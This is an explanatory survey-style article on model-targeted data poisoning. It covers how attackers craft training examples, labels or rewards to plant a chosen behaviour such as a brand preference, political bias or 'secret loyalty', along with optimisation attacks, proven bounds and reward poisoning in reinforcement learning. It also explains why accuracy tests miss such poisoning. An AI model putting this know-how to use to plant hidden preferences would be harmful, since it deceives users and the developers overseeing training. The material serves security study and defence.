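# Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks: How Tampered Training Data Shapes What a Model Prefers

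## What model-targeted poisoning is and how it differs from attacks on accuracy

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker tampers with examples, labels or feedback, and someone else unknowingly trains a model on the result. The earliest attacks made the model perform worse, as when a spam filter began to throw out legitimate mail and its owners could no longer use it. In model-targeted poisoning, the attacker instead wants to produce a particular model, such as a chatbot that recommends one brand of phone or speaks badly of one politician, and wants it to work normally in every other respect.

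*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that finds a supplier's promotions have started going to its spam folder. A competitor of the supplier had sent many spam emails containing the supplier's name, and the filter, which learns from incoming mail, came to associate the name with spam. The filter could still sort mail from other senders as well as before.

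### How training fits a model to data

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. A simple classifier may have a few dozen of them and a large language model has billions. A training example pairs an input x with a desired output y, the label. A loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on that example: the loss is small when the model's output is close to y and large when it is far off. Training is a search for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all N examples, usually with a penalty R(θ) on extreme parameter values:

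minimise over θ: (1/N) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + C · R(θ)

For large models, an algorithm does this in many small steps, each shifting the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The formula doesn't depend on who supplied an example, so a poisoned example has the same weight in the sum as a clean one.

Suppose a website's model of a restaurant has a single parameter, the estimated quality, and the loss is the squared difference between that parameter and each visitor's rating. The average rating gives the lowest total loss, so if 99 visitors have each given three stars, training arrives at 3. An attacker who wants the model to arrive at exactly 3.5 needs to add 33 five-star ratings, since (99 × 3 + 33 × 5) / 132 = 3.5. If the website accepted any number as a rating, a single rating of 53 would be enough. No number of five-star ratings can bring the parameter all the way to 5 while the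 honest ratings stay in the data. Real models are far more complicated, but what an attacker can achieve still depends on how many examples they control and what those examples may contain.

### Where outsiders' data enters a language model

Developers train language models in stages, and each stage uses data from different people. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a typical sequence taken from OpenAI's InstructGPT.

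In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web. Nobody has to write labels, because the next token in the text serves as the desired output. The NIST taxonomy cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters should be trained on 11 trillion tokens. No developer can read that much text, and anyone who publishes on the web may end up contributing to it. Some datasets are also distributed as lists of web addresses, so the content at an address can change after the list is made.

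Developers then instruction-tune the model on a much smaller set of requests with good answers. In the next stage, preference learning, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, which yields a preference pair. A reward model learns from many such pairs to score answers, and further training adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. Developers often gather data for both stages from many people, and an attacker can be one of them.

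Many companies build on a model that someone else pretrained, and they inherit whatever went into it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which planted behaviour survived the new owner's fine-tuning.

### What the attacker wants

The crudest goal of poisoning is to lower a model's accuracy across the board. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, calls this indiscriminate poisoning. The NIST taxonomy calls it availability poisoning because users can no longer rely on the system for its normal service. Lowering accuracy this way is not easy. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) describes an earlier attack that added poisoned examples amounting to 3% of the clean data. The attack lowered a small neural network's accuracy on handwritten digits by 1.11 percentage points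 and a larger network's accuracy on a standard set of photographs by 5.54 points.

Other attackers want the model to misclassify one input. For example, they might want it to label a certain photograph of a dog as a parrot while still labeling all other dogs and parrots correctly. Both surveys call this targeted poisoning.

An attacker can also target a subgroup. In the experiments in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020), the subgroup was a cluster of people with low incomes. The clean model classified all of them correctly, and the simulated attacker wanted the poisoned model to classify all of them as high earners. For language models, the subgroup may be the speakers of a dialect, a case that *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines.

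A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In a 2017 demonstration, a traffic-sign classifier labelled ordinary stop signs correctly but classified a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign. Backdoor attacks normally require some control over both the training data and the inputs that the finished model receives.

Finally, the attacker may want to shift a preference everywhere. There is no special photograph and no sticker. Whoever asks about phones gets an answer that leans towards the same brand. (To say that a model prefers a brand means only that its answers regularly favour it.)

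This last goal fits badly into both taxonomies. Cinà and colleagues define their three categories by whether the model misclassifies test inputs in general, specific inputs, or inputs that carry a trigger. They then distinguish attackers who want a particular wrong class from those who want any wrong class. But a model that recommends one decent phone over another hasn't chosen a wrong class.

The NIST taxonomy comes closer, because its heading "integrity violation" covers any output that serves the attacker's objective instead of the system's intended one, which clearly includes a planted preference. The narrower category of targeted poisoning fits less well. Vassilev and colleagues define it as changing the model's prediction on a small number of chosen samples, whereas a brand preference affects an open-ended stream of requests that the attacker will never see. They do mention chatbots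 that recommend fraudulent products, but under indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while in use. Poisoning needs no such page when the model answers, because the behaviour is already in the parameters. The taxonomy also uses the term "model poisoning", but for tampering directly with a model or its training procedure, which is different from poisoning data to reach a target model.

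More recent work has only partly closed the gap. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) still describes attacks ranging from label flipping, which degrades overall performance, to backdoors, which leave it intact. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, examined 65 papers and concluded that the terms inherited from classification are "not fully equipped for generative LLM settings". Their own terms "meta-task" and "identity trigger" are more useful here. A meta-task is a condition that the model's output should satisfy, such as expressing a certain opinion, and a scoring function rates from 0 to 1 how far an output satisfies it. With an identity trigger, the attacker leaves the user's input unchanged and still expects the behaviour to appear.

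A model that turns negative whenever a certain politician comes up is a borderline case, because the politician's name could count as a trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned language models, classifies this as a backdoor called "entity-specific steering", alongside attacks that make a model misclassify harmful requests as safe. One can define backdoors that way, but a politician's name differs greatly in practice from an odd code word, because ordinary users type the name without an attacker having to get it into the input.

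### What the attacker can change

Most studies assume the attacker can tamper with the data in only some ways. Suya and colleagues assume an attacker who can add examples but can't change or delete existing ones, because that usually requires administrative access to the system. This is the natural assumption for text from the web. In a label-flipping attack, by contrast, the attacker changes only the labels, for example by relabeling a picture of a dog as "parrot".

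The third possibility is to alter the content but keep the labels correct, which researchers call clean-label poisoning. It matters when someone other than the attacker labels the data. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared platform but antivirus software labels them as malicious or benign. With images, a clean-label attacker typically makes changes too faint for a person to notice. This is harder with text because, as Fendley and colleagues point out, inserting the single word "no" can completely change how a person understands a sentence.

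What counts as a label for a language model depends on the stage of training. When people compare answers, the label is their judgment of which answer is better, and flipping it means swapping the preferred and rejected answers. In instruction tuning, the example answer serves as the label. In pretraining, the text is also the label, so whoever writes the text controls both.

An attacker can plant a preference in a model even when every poisoned example is correctly labeled. Fendley and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on instruction tuning that tied the names James Bond and Joe Biden to positive sentiment. In its clean-label version, every poisoned example had to carry a label that a human would also have chosen, such as "positive" for "I like Joe Biden." Someone who checked these examples one at a time would find no mistakes, because the bias comes from which examples are included.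 By the same logic, an attacker could bias a model by removing examples, but Fendley and colleagues found almost no research on that.

### Two senses of "model-targeted"

In the strict sense, a model-targeted poisoning attack has two steps. The attacker first chooses a target model, meaning a particular set of parameters that meets their goal, and then looks for poisoned examples that make training end at or near those parameters. The restaurant rating of 3.5 was a target model with one parameter. Suya and colleagues distinguish this approach from objective-driven poisoning, in which the attacker picks a quantity, such as the model's error rate, and searches directly for data that increase it. Because a model-targeted attacker chooses the target separately, the same algorithm for finding the examples works whatever the reason for that choice.

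Strict model-targeted poisoning can be a way to degrade accuracy, because the attacker can choose an inaccurate model as the target. For a classifier that tells handwritten ones from sevens, Suya and colleagues set targets with test accuracies as low as 83.3%, while the clean model reached 98.9%. Lu and colleagues use both "model-targeted" and "indiscriminate" in a paper title to describe the same attacks. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, a paper from 2025, also uses "model-targeted" for attacks that aim at a model with low test accuracy, and contrasts them with its own targets, which get just one test sample wrong.

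In the broad sense, the attacker specifies a behaviour and does not care which parameters produce it. Nearly all attacks on language models work this way, since nobody can usefully write down billions of parameters in advance. The attacker supplies examples of the target behaviour, and training finds parameters that fit them. The attacker can still specify the behaviour quite exactly. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of poisoning against instruction-tuned models, includes attacks that make a model insert one fixed string into its answers, such as the name of a country, and others that make it insert any member of a category, such as any country in Central America. It also varies how often the entity should appear (once or five times) and how long the answer should be (100, 500 or 1,000 words).

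Lu and colleagues point out that an attacker can target a whole set of models that share a desired property, and that the attack succeeds if training can produce any model in the set. This connects the two senses, because a target behaviour defines such a set. Reaching any model in the set should be easier than reaching one specific model, but the mathematical guarantees do not carry over. Suya and colleagues proved that their attack converges on a single chosen model, and only for simple models whose loss has no misleading local low points.

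From here on, "target model" always refers to parameters and "target behaviour" to what the trained model does. The most ambitious target behaviour is a secret loyalty, an undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests.

The two senses also call for different measurements. For the strict sense, researchers can measure how far the trained model is from the target. For the broad sense, they report the attack success rate, which is the share of test questions on which the trained model shows the target behaviour. If the behaviour comes in degrees, they average scores from 0 to 1 instead. They usually also report the poison share, which is the fraction of training examples that are poisoned, and some measure of how well the model does on everything else.

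### Why test accuracy is a poor alarm

Vassilev and colleagues note that developers can usually detect accuracy-degrading poisoning by monitoring standard performance metrics, although by then they have already paid for the training. In their shorter overview, Cinà and colleagues consider a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model and checks its accuracy on delivery. The check would reveal badly degraded accuracy, but a model that errs only where the attacker wants it to would pass.

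A poisoning attack can reverse every answer about its target while barely changing the model's accuracy. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 10 of them about the target entity, and a clean model answers 950 correctly. Poisoning then reverses all ten answers about the entity, an attack success rate of 100% on those questions, and leaves the other 990 unchanged. If all ten were originally correct, accuracy drops from 95.0% to 94.0%. If five were correct and five wrong, accuracy does not change. It can never move by more than one point. Random sampling of 1,000 questions gives a score of 95% a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a tester with a fresh set of questions could not tell this attack from chance.

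That example makes the tester's job easier than it often is, because it assumes that the questions have correct answers. Many questions about preferences don't, such as which of two good phones to buy or whether a minister did well in office. A test of accuracy can't score answers to these questions, so a preference that appears only in them doesn't change the model's measured accuracy.

A fall in accuracy is still worth investigating, since some experiments on pretraining text show that directed poisoning can do general damage as a side effect. But a steady score does little to rule out poisoning. A tester can also ask the model many questions about the target entity and compare its answers with those of a clean model, but must first guess which of the many possible brands, politicians and countries the attacker targeted.

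## Computing the poisoned examples that lead to a chosen model

An attacker who has chosen a target model still has to find data that will produce it. To judge a candidate set of poisoned examples, the attacker has to work out which model the developer would get from it, which is itself an optimisation problem.

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, wrote this down as a problem with two levels:

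choose D to minimise: distance(θ(D), θ*) + effort(D, D₀)

where θ(D) minimises the training loss on D

D₀ is the original training data, D is the data after tampering, and θ* is the target model. The first term is small when training on D produces a model close to θ*, and the second is small when D differs little from D₀, which matters if the attacker wants to avoid detection. The attacker chooses D at the upper level and the model is trained on D at the lower level, so changing D also changes the lower-level solution.

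### Replacing training with an equation

Two-level problems are NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every one of them in a reasonable time. Mei and Zhu avoided this difficulty for learners with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which is at its lowest wherever its slope is zero. The attacker can therefore reduce the two levels to one by replacing the condition "θ is the result of training on D" with an equation that sets the gradient of the training loss (its slope in every parameter) to zero at θ. If the learner also restricts which parameters are allowed, the attacker adds a few more conditions, which together with the equation are known as the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions.

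The attacker can use the same equation to work out how the model responds to small changes in the data. If one example shifts slightly, the parameters have to shift too to keep the gradient at zero, and the attacker can use calculus to find a formula for how much. The attacker can then nudge the data in the direction that brings the model closer to the target, solve for the new model, and repeat.

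In one experiment, Mei and Zhu attacked a support vector machine (SVM) that predicted whether a wine was good, using data on 11 measured properties of 1,600 wines. An SVM separates two classes with a flat boundary and penalises examples that lie on the wrong side of it or too close to it. The fictitious attacker wanted the model to make it seem that only alcohol content mattered. Mei and Zhu created the target model by relabelling the wines by alcohol content alone and training a separate SVM on them. Their attack reached this target with an effort of 370, while a simpler method, which moved each wine to the nearest position that fitted the target, needed 515. In a second experiment, they made a spam filter ignore the word "credit" with an effort of 232, compared with 390 for setting that word's frequency to zero in every email. Both targets concern how much weight a model gives to something,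 so they are closer to a planted preference than to a planted error.

A third example shows that the best attack depends on how effort is defined. A straight line fitted to the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year between 1900 and 2000 slopes down by about 0.1 days per year. The attacker wants to hide this warming trend by changing the yearly counts. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the attack that takes the least effort spreads them over the whole century. With a slope of exactly −0.1, it subtracts five days from the count for 1900, adds five to the count for 2000, and makes proportionally smaller changes in between. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the easiest attack changes only one year, at either end of the record, by about 172 days. Anyone who glanced at the data would notice that single large change, but the smaller changes would probably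 go unnoticed.

The method requires a convex learner and an attacker who knows the learning algorithm completely. The attacker must also be able to change the data by small amounts, which excludes flipping labels. In all three examples the attacker edits existing records, whereas someone who posts text on the web can only add new ones. The attacker's optimization problem is usually not convex, even though the training problem is. Suya and colleagues point out that attacks that follow a gradient in this way often get stuck at poor solutions.

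### The KKT attack

In 2018 Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang used the optimality conditions differently, in a KKT attack that keeps the target model fixed. The gradient of the loss on the clean data is known at that model, so the attacker only has to find poisoned points whose gradients cancel it.

If n poisoned points can make training produce a certain two-class classifier, then the same classifier can be produced with at most n points that are all copies of just two distinct points, one from each class. The attacker can therefore search for two points and the number of copies of each. For an SVM, this search is a convex problem and much easier than searching for thousands of different points.

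The attacker has to fix the total number of poisoned points before starting and rerun the whole optimisation to try another number. The method does not determine how many points will be enough. Suya and colleagues suspect that the attack usually fails because attackers try to match the target model exactly with far fewer points than an exact match requires. For logistic regression, another standard linear classifier, the optimisation is no longer convex and becomes very hard to solve. The attack also scales badly to more than two classes.

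### Adding one point at a time

The attack by Suya and colleagues doesn't try to find the whole set of poisoned points at once. The attacker starts with the clean data and a target model θ*, and then does the following:

1. Train a model on the clean data plus any poisoned points found so far. Call it the current model, θₜ.
2. Among all possible inputs and labels, find the point (x, y) where the current model's loss exceeds the target's loss by the most.
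3. Add that point to the poisoned set.
4. Go back to the first step, and stop when the largest gap in loss is below a chosen threshold.

Adding a point that the target model fits well and the current model fits badly pulls the next model toward the target, because the point counts as evidence for the target during training. The attack also finds points in a useful order, so an attacker who can add only 500 of them can use the first 500. With the KKT attack, they would have to start again.

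The repeated training seems to require a lot of computation. Suya and colleagues found that adding two copies of each point per round roughly halved the running time on one dataset and lowered attack success by at most 0.7 percentage points.

Take a mean fitted by squared loss, like the restaurant rating. There are 100 clean numbers that average 0, so the clean model is 0. The attacker wants it to be 1 and may add any numbers between −5 and 5. For a current model θ, the gap in loss at a number x is

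(x − θ)² − (x − 1)² = 2x(1 − θ) + θ² − 1

While θ is below 1, this grows with x, so the algorithm picks the largest number allowed, 5. After k rounds the mean is 5k / (100 + k), which is 0.45 after 10 rounds, 0.83 after 20, and exactly 1 after 25. At that point, 25 of the 125 numbers are poisoned, or 20%.

### Distance and convergence

The gap in step 2 also serves as a measure of how far apart two models are. Suya and colleagues define the loss-based distance from a model θ₁ to a model θ₂ as

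D(θ₁, θ₂) = max over (x, y) of [ℓ(θ₁; x, y) − ℓ(θ₂; x, y)]

The distance from one model to another is the largest amount by which the first model's loss exceeds the second's on any single data point. If this distance is at most ε, the first model is "ε-close" to the second. In the example, the distance from the clean model to the target is 9, because at x = 5 the clean model has a loss of 25 and the target has a loss of 16. The distance falls to 4.7 after 10 rounds, to 1.4 after 20, and to zero after 25.

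The measure isn't symmetric, so it isn't a distance in the mathematical sense, but it does compare how models behave. Two models that are ε-close in both directions have almost the same loss on every possible input. For the loss that SVMs use, Suya and colleagues proved that models close in this sense also have similar parameters, which connects the measure to the strict idea of a target model.

Their main theorem says that within T rounds the attack produces a model that is ε-close to the target, with

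ε = [α(T) + L(θ*; D₀) − L(θ₀; D₀)] / (γ · T)

L is the total loss over a dataset, θ₀ is the clean model, and γ is a positive constant that depends on the target and the task. (The version in the proof also adds the difference between the two models' regularisation penalties.) α(T) comes from the theory of online learning, in which a learner receives examples one at a time and retrains after each. It is an upper bound on the learner's regret, which is how much more loss the learner accumulates than the best fixed model would have.

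The proof treats the developer's training as an online learner and the attacker as the source of its examples. In each round, the attacker picks the example on which the current model's loss exceeds the target model's by the most. If this gap stayed large, the learner's regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. But under the theorem's conditions, regret grows only like log T, so the gap has to shrink at a rate of about log T / T.

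Those conditions are fairly demanding. The loss must be convex and must not change arbitrarily fast as the parameters change, and the regularisation penalty must be strongly convex, curving upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. (A strongly convex loss with an ordinary convex penalty also works.) There must be some dataset on which training would produce the target. The attacker must know the clean data, the type of model and the training procedure, be able to add any point in the input space with any label, and be able to find the point with the largest gap. A standard solver can find this point for an SVM. For logistic regression the attacker has to use an approximate search, but a similar guarantee holds if the search always gets within a constant factor of the true maximum.

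The formula's numerator contains the target's extra loss on the clean data, so a target that fits the clean data nearly as well as the clean model does should take fewer points to reach. Suya and colleagues tested this with an SVM that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. They made two targets, each with an error rate of about 15%, but the first had a total loss of 5,428 on the clean data and the second had 4,642. The attack needed 6,762 points to get close to the first and 3,206 to get close to the second.

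A model that differs from the clean one only in how it treats a single group or product will tend to have nearly the same loss on the clean data. Such a model is hard to spot by its accuracy, and the theorem suggests that an attacker can also produce it with comparatively few poisoned examples.

### The fewest points that could work

The second theorem puts a floor under the number of poisoned points for any attack, however clever. For training to end at the target, the target must have a lower total loss than every rival model on the clean and poisoned data combined. Take any rival θ. On the clean data it may be ahead of the target by L(θ*; D₀) − L(θ; D₀). Each poisoned point can reduce that lead by no more than the largest gap in loss between the two models. Without regularisation, the poison count therefore has to be at least

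[L(θ*; D₀) − L(θ; D₀)] / max over (x, y) of [ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ*; x, y)]

With regularisation, the difference in penalties appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The inequality holds for every rival model, so the rival that gives the highest value gives the best bound. It is impossible to check every rival, but the attack already produces many intermediate models, so Suya and colleagues evaluate the formula at each of these and keep the highest result.

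For the mean, the formula simplifies to 100(1 + θ) / (9 − θ). If the rival is the clean model (θ = 0), the bound is 11.1, so an attack needs at least 12 points. The bound rises toward 25 as the rival approaches the target at θ = 1. Using the intermediate model after 24 rounds as the rival gives 24.5, so an attack needs at least 25 points. The algorithm used 25, so no attack could have used fewer.

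An attacker who wants a mean of 6 instead cannot reach it, just as the restaurant's rating could not reach 5. The algorithm keeps adding fives, and after 400 rounds the mean reaches 4. From then on, no number in the permitted range of −5 to 5 has a lower loss under the target than under the current model. The lower bound on the number of points required grows without limit as the rival approaches 4.

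### Results on income data and images

Suya and colleagues ran their attack on the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records used to predict whether a person has a high income, with 15,682 training examples. Their targets were the models described earlier that classify everyone in a certain low-income cluster as a high earner. They also ran it on two image datasets, the handwritten ones and sevens and a small set of dog and fish photographs called Dogfish, where the targets were less accurate models. The figures below are for SVMs.

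| Data | Target | Points used | Lower bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | first subgroup misclassified | 1,866 | 1,667 | 1.12 |
| Adult | second subgroup misclassified | 2,097 | 1,831 | 1.15 |
| Adult | third subgroup misclassified | 2,163 | 1,863 | 1.16 |
| Ones and sevens | 5% error | 1,737 | 874 | 1.99 |
| Ones and sevens | 10% error | 5,458 | 3,850 | 1.42 |
| Ones and sevens | 15% error | 6,192 | 4,904 | 1.26 |
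| Dogfish | 10% error | 32 | 15 | 2.13 |
| Dogfish | 20% error | 89 | 45 | 1.98 |
| Dogfish | 30% error | 169 | 83 | 2.04 |

On the income data, the attack was close to optimal. On the images, it sometimes used twice as many points as the lower bound, so either a more efficient attack exists or the bound is too low. Suya and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because the bound peaked midway through the attack and further rounds didn't raise it. The bounds are for the models the attack reached, which were very near but not identical to the chosen targets.

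The new attack was much more effective than the KKT attack against logistic regression. With 1,630 poisoned points aimed at the second subgroup, it cut the model's accuracy on that subgroup to 0.5%, while the KKT attack, given the same target and number of points, left it at 95.8%. The results were closer for SVMs. On the first subgroup, the KKT attack cut accuracy to 1.1% with four fifths of the 1,866 poisoned points, but only to 15.4% with all of them. When the goal was to lower overall accuracy, the two attacks did about equally well against SVMs.

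A much cruder method also did surprisingly well, so an attacker with a narrow enough target may not need to optimise the poisoned examples. In a separate test on the income data, Suya and colleagues copied random members of the subgroup, flipped their labels and added them to the training set. Against an SVM, 1,268 flipped copies cut accuracy on the second subgroup to 2.8%, while the same number of points from their own attack cut it to zero. On the other two subgroups, flipping left accuracy at 31.4% and 15.5%. They suggest that members of a small subgroup resemble one another, so mislabelled copies of some affect the rest. The data also had few features to optimise, since 53 of the 57 were yes-or-no.

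These attacks used a lot of poison. The 1,866 points for the first subgroup amount to a poison share of about 10.6%, and few outsiders could supply a tenth of a developer's data. (Poison counts for language models, which later sections cover, look very different.)

### When a target is out of reach

Lu and colleagues asked the related question of whether any set of poisoned examples of a given size can make training produce a given target model. They measure poison relative to the clean data, so a ratio of 1 means one poisoned example for every clean one, or a poison share of 50%.

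They call a target reachable at a given ratio if some set of poisoned examples has a gradient at the target that cancels the gradient of the clean data. In the example of the mean, the 100 clean numbers have a combined gradient of 200 at the target of 1. Each added 5 has a gradient of −8, so it takes 25 of them to cancel 200, as before.

Without the limit of 5, a single added number of 101 has a gradient of −200 and is enough to reach the target, like the single restaurant rating of 53. Lu and colleagues proved that in least-squares regression generally, an attacker who can use inputs of any size can reach every target with any amount of poison above zero, because one example's gradient can be arbitrarily large.

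Logistic regression behaves differently, even when inputs can be of any size. Let w be the target's parameters and g the average gradient of the clean data at w, and multiply the two together as vectors. If the product ⟨w, g⟩ is positive, the clean data pull the parameters back towards zero. This typically happens when the target contradicts the clean labels, since a confidently wrong model can lower its loss by becoming less confident. The poisoned examples have to push the parameters outward again. But only examples that the target already classifies correctly push outward, and the more confidently it classifies them, the weaker their gradient gets. The most that any example can contribute to the product is about 0.28. This leads to a threshold for the ratio of poisoned to clean examples:

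τ = max(⟨w, g⟩ / 0.28, 0)

Poisoned data can make w the outcome of training if the poisoning ratio is above τ, but not if it is below. Computing τ requires only the target and the clean data, without training a model or searching for poisoned points. Lu and colleagues tested the threshold on a toy problem with two input features, using a range of target models that misclassified every example. Their attack reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% only when the ratio was at or above τ.

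The threshold depends heavily on how confident the target is. Suppose a target misclassifies every clean example with a score of −1, where a negative score means a wrong answer and a larger magnitude means more confidence. The formula then gives a threshold of about 2.6 poisoned examples for each clean one. Dividing all of the target's parameters by ten leaves its mistakes unchanged but changes the scores to −0.1, which lowers the threshold to about 0.19. An attacker who cares about what the model does, and not about its exact parameters, can choose the scaled-down target because it requires fewer poisoned examples.

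The result also qualifies the two-point fact behind the KKT attack. Two distinct points may suffice to reach a target, but the attacker may have to repeat them so often that they outnumber the clean data.

Lu and colleagues refined the KKT attack into Gradient Canceling. This method computes the clean data's gradient at the target model once, then adjusts the poisoned inputs step by step until their combined gradient cancels the clean data's gradient. Unlike the attack by Suya and colleagues, it needs no retraining along the way.

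### Neural networks

These guarantees depend mainly on the loss being convex. A neural network's loss isn't, so a zero gradient doesn't show that training will end at that point. Lu and colleagues can still derive a threshold from the network's last layer. The target is unreachable if the ratio is below this threshold, but it may also be unreachable above it. The same holds for classifiers with more than two classes. The provable threshold for ten classes is about a quarter of the one for two, but they used the two-class value in their experiments because it predicted the results better.

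The targets were trained networks whose parameters had been altered directly to make them less accurate. One target for an image classifier was 21.69 percentage points less accurate than the clean network, and its estimated threshold was a poison-to-clean ratio of 1.29. Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by 19.98 points at that ratio. With poison at only 3% of the clean data, it still lowered accuracy by 13.73 points, compared with 5.54 for the earlier attack. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the target was 70.87 points less accurate and the estimated threshold was 1.15, but a ratio of 0.1 was enough to lower accuracy by 63.83 points.

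The threshold τ marks where an attacker can reach the exact target, but most of the damage can occur well below it, so a developer can't treat a ratio below τ as safe. These drops are partly due to unusual inputs, though. When Lu and colleagues restricted the poisoned images to the range of values found in the clean ones, the 63.83-point drop shrank to 26.77 points.

Suya and colleagues also tried their attack on a small neural network, although their theorems don't cover it. The original version reduced the gap in loss to the target as intended, but it failed because accuracy on the targeted digit fell by less than 2%, even with about half as many poisoned points as clean ones. They could only speculate about why. The attack began to work after they allowed only real images of the targeted digit with the wrong label as poisoned points, trained on all the data at once instead of in batches,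 and gave every model the same starting parameters. When the attacker didn't know the developer's starting parameters, the results varied widely between runs but still beat random label flipping. The attack remained unstable on convolutional networks, the usual type for images.

More recent work mostly doesn't use target parameters. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) returns to the two-level problem without using optimality conditions. It differentiates through the entire training run to compute how a slight change to each poisoned example would affect the finished model's performance. It then adjusts the examples, trains a fresh model from a random start and repeats. The resulting attack outperformed Gradient Canceling by an order of magnitude and left the network no more accurate than a single-layer one trained on random image features. The attack was designed to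 lower accuracy. The same calculation should work just as well with a score for some target behaviour, but the poisoning experiment didn't include that.

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* notes that existing methods for attacking a single input all solve simplified versions of the problem. For instance, some keep the layers that turn an image into features fixed, and others only approximate the gradient at the target. These methods generally work, but their success varies substantially from one input to the next.

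Nearly all of this research assumes an attacker who knows the clean data and the training procedure. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes the attacker can also see the parameters at every step of training. These assumptions are sensible for finding the worst case, but they don't fit someone who posts web pages hoping to influence a commercial language model. That person has never seen the rest of the training data and can't run the training.

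## Poisoned rewards that teach a chosen policy

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting. At each step it is in some state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the agent looks for one that earns as much reward as possible over time. The reward may be a game score, a click on an advertisement or, for a language model, a score from a reward model trained on human comparisons.

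The agent learns which actions are best only from their rewards, so an attacker who can alter the rewards can decide which policy looks best. In small problems, the attacker can write out the target policy in full, with one action per state. A target policy written this way is as exact as a target model, but it describes what the agent does.

### Altering recorded rewards

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that learns from a fixed set of records, each containing a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The agent averages the rewards for each action in each state, estimates where each action tends to lead, and computes the best policy from these estimates. The attacker sees all the records and knows how the agent learns, but can change only the rewards.

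Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on, with each later step counting for less by a factor γ. If r⁰ stands for the original rewards, r for the altered ones and π† for the target policy, the attacker's problem is:

choose r to minimise: ‖r − r⁰‖

so that Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every action a other than π†(s)

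The margin ε makes the target policy strictly better than the alternatives. The double bars stand for the size of the change, which the attacker can define as the sum of the absolute changes, the square root of the summed squares, or the largest single change.

This is also a two-level problem, but much easier than most in the previous section. Q normally involves a maximum, because the agent will take the best available action at each later step. If the attack succeeds, the best action is always the one in the target policy, so the attacker can replace the maximum with that action's value. All the constraints are then linear, and a standard solver can find the attack that changes the rewards least. Ma and colleagues also proved that a solution exists for every target policy.

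A simple example has one state and two actions, such as showing a customer product A or product B. There are 1,000 records for each action, with average rewards of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The attacker wants B ahead by 0.05, so the difference has to shift by 0.25. The attack with the smallest total squared change lowers each of A's rewards by 0.125 and raises each of B's by 0.125, which gives averages of 0.475 and 0.525. The squared changes add up to 2,000 × 0.125² = 31.25. Lowering only A's rewards, by 0.25 each, would double that total to 62.5.

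If the attacker adds up absolute changes instead, both versions total 250, and so does a more selective one. If the rewards are clicks recorded as 0 or 1, the attacker can change 125 of A's 600 clicks to 0 and 125 of B's 0s to 1, leaving 1,750 of the 2,000 records unchanged. Ma and colleagues point out that such sparse attacks can be easier to carry out and harder to detect.

Promoting an option takes less total change to the rewards when the option has few records. If B had only 100 records, the best attack would raise each of B's rewards by about 0.227 and lower each of A's by about 0.023, for a total squared change of 5.7.

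The attacker can estimate the cost before solving anything. When size means the square root of the summed squares, the cheapest attack satisfies

½(1 − γ) · Δ · √n ≤ ‖r − r⁰‖ ≤ ½(1 + γ) · Δ · √N

Here Δ is the largest lead that any rival action has over the target's action in the clean data, plus the margin. N is the total number of records, and n is the smallest number of records for any state-action pair. For products A and B, Δ is 0.25 and γ is 0 because there are no later steps, so the lower bound is 3.95 and the upper bound is 5.59. The actual size of the reward change is √31.25, or 5.59, which equals the upper bound.

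In longer tasks, the attack can spread its changes along a route. Ma and colleagues had an agent cross a small maze with two exits, where the nearer exit gave a reward of 1 and the farther one gave 2. Each step subtracted 1, so an agent trained on the original rewards went to the nearer exit. The attack sent it to the farther exit with a reward change of size 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards. In another test, a simulated vehicle learned from 400 records to drive to a certain point. A reward change of size 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards, made it learn to stop near a different point. The vehicle's controller could only learn forces that were linear in position and velocity, which limited the target policies the attacker could choose.

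### Altering what actions lead to

An attacker may instead be able to change the environment's dynamics, the probabilities of reaching each state after an action. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, give the example of inventory management, where supply and demand determine what happens after an order. Their agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, and the attacker wants the target policy to beat every other policy by a margin ε.

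With 100 states and two actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies, too many to compare. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only has to check the target policy against the 100 policies that differ from it in a single state.

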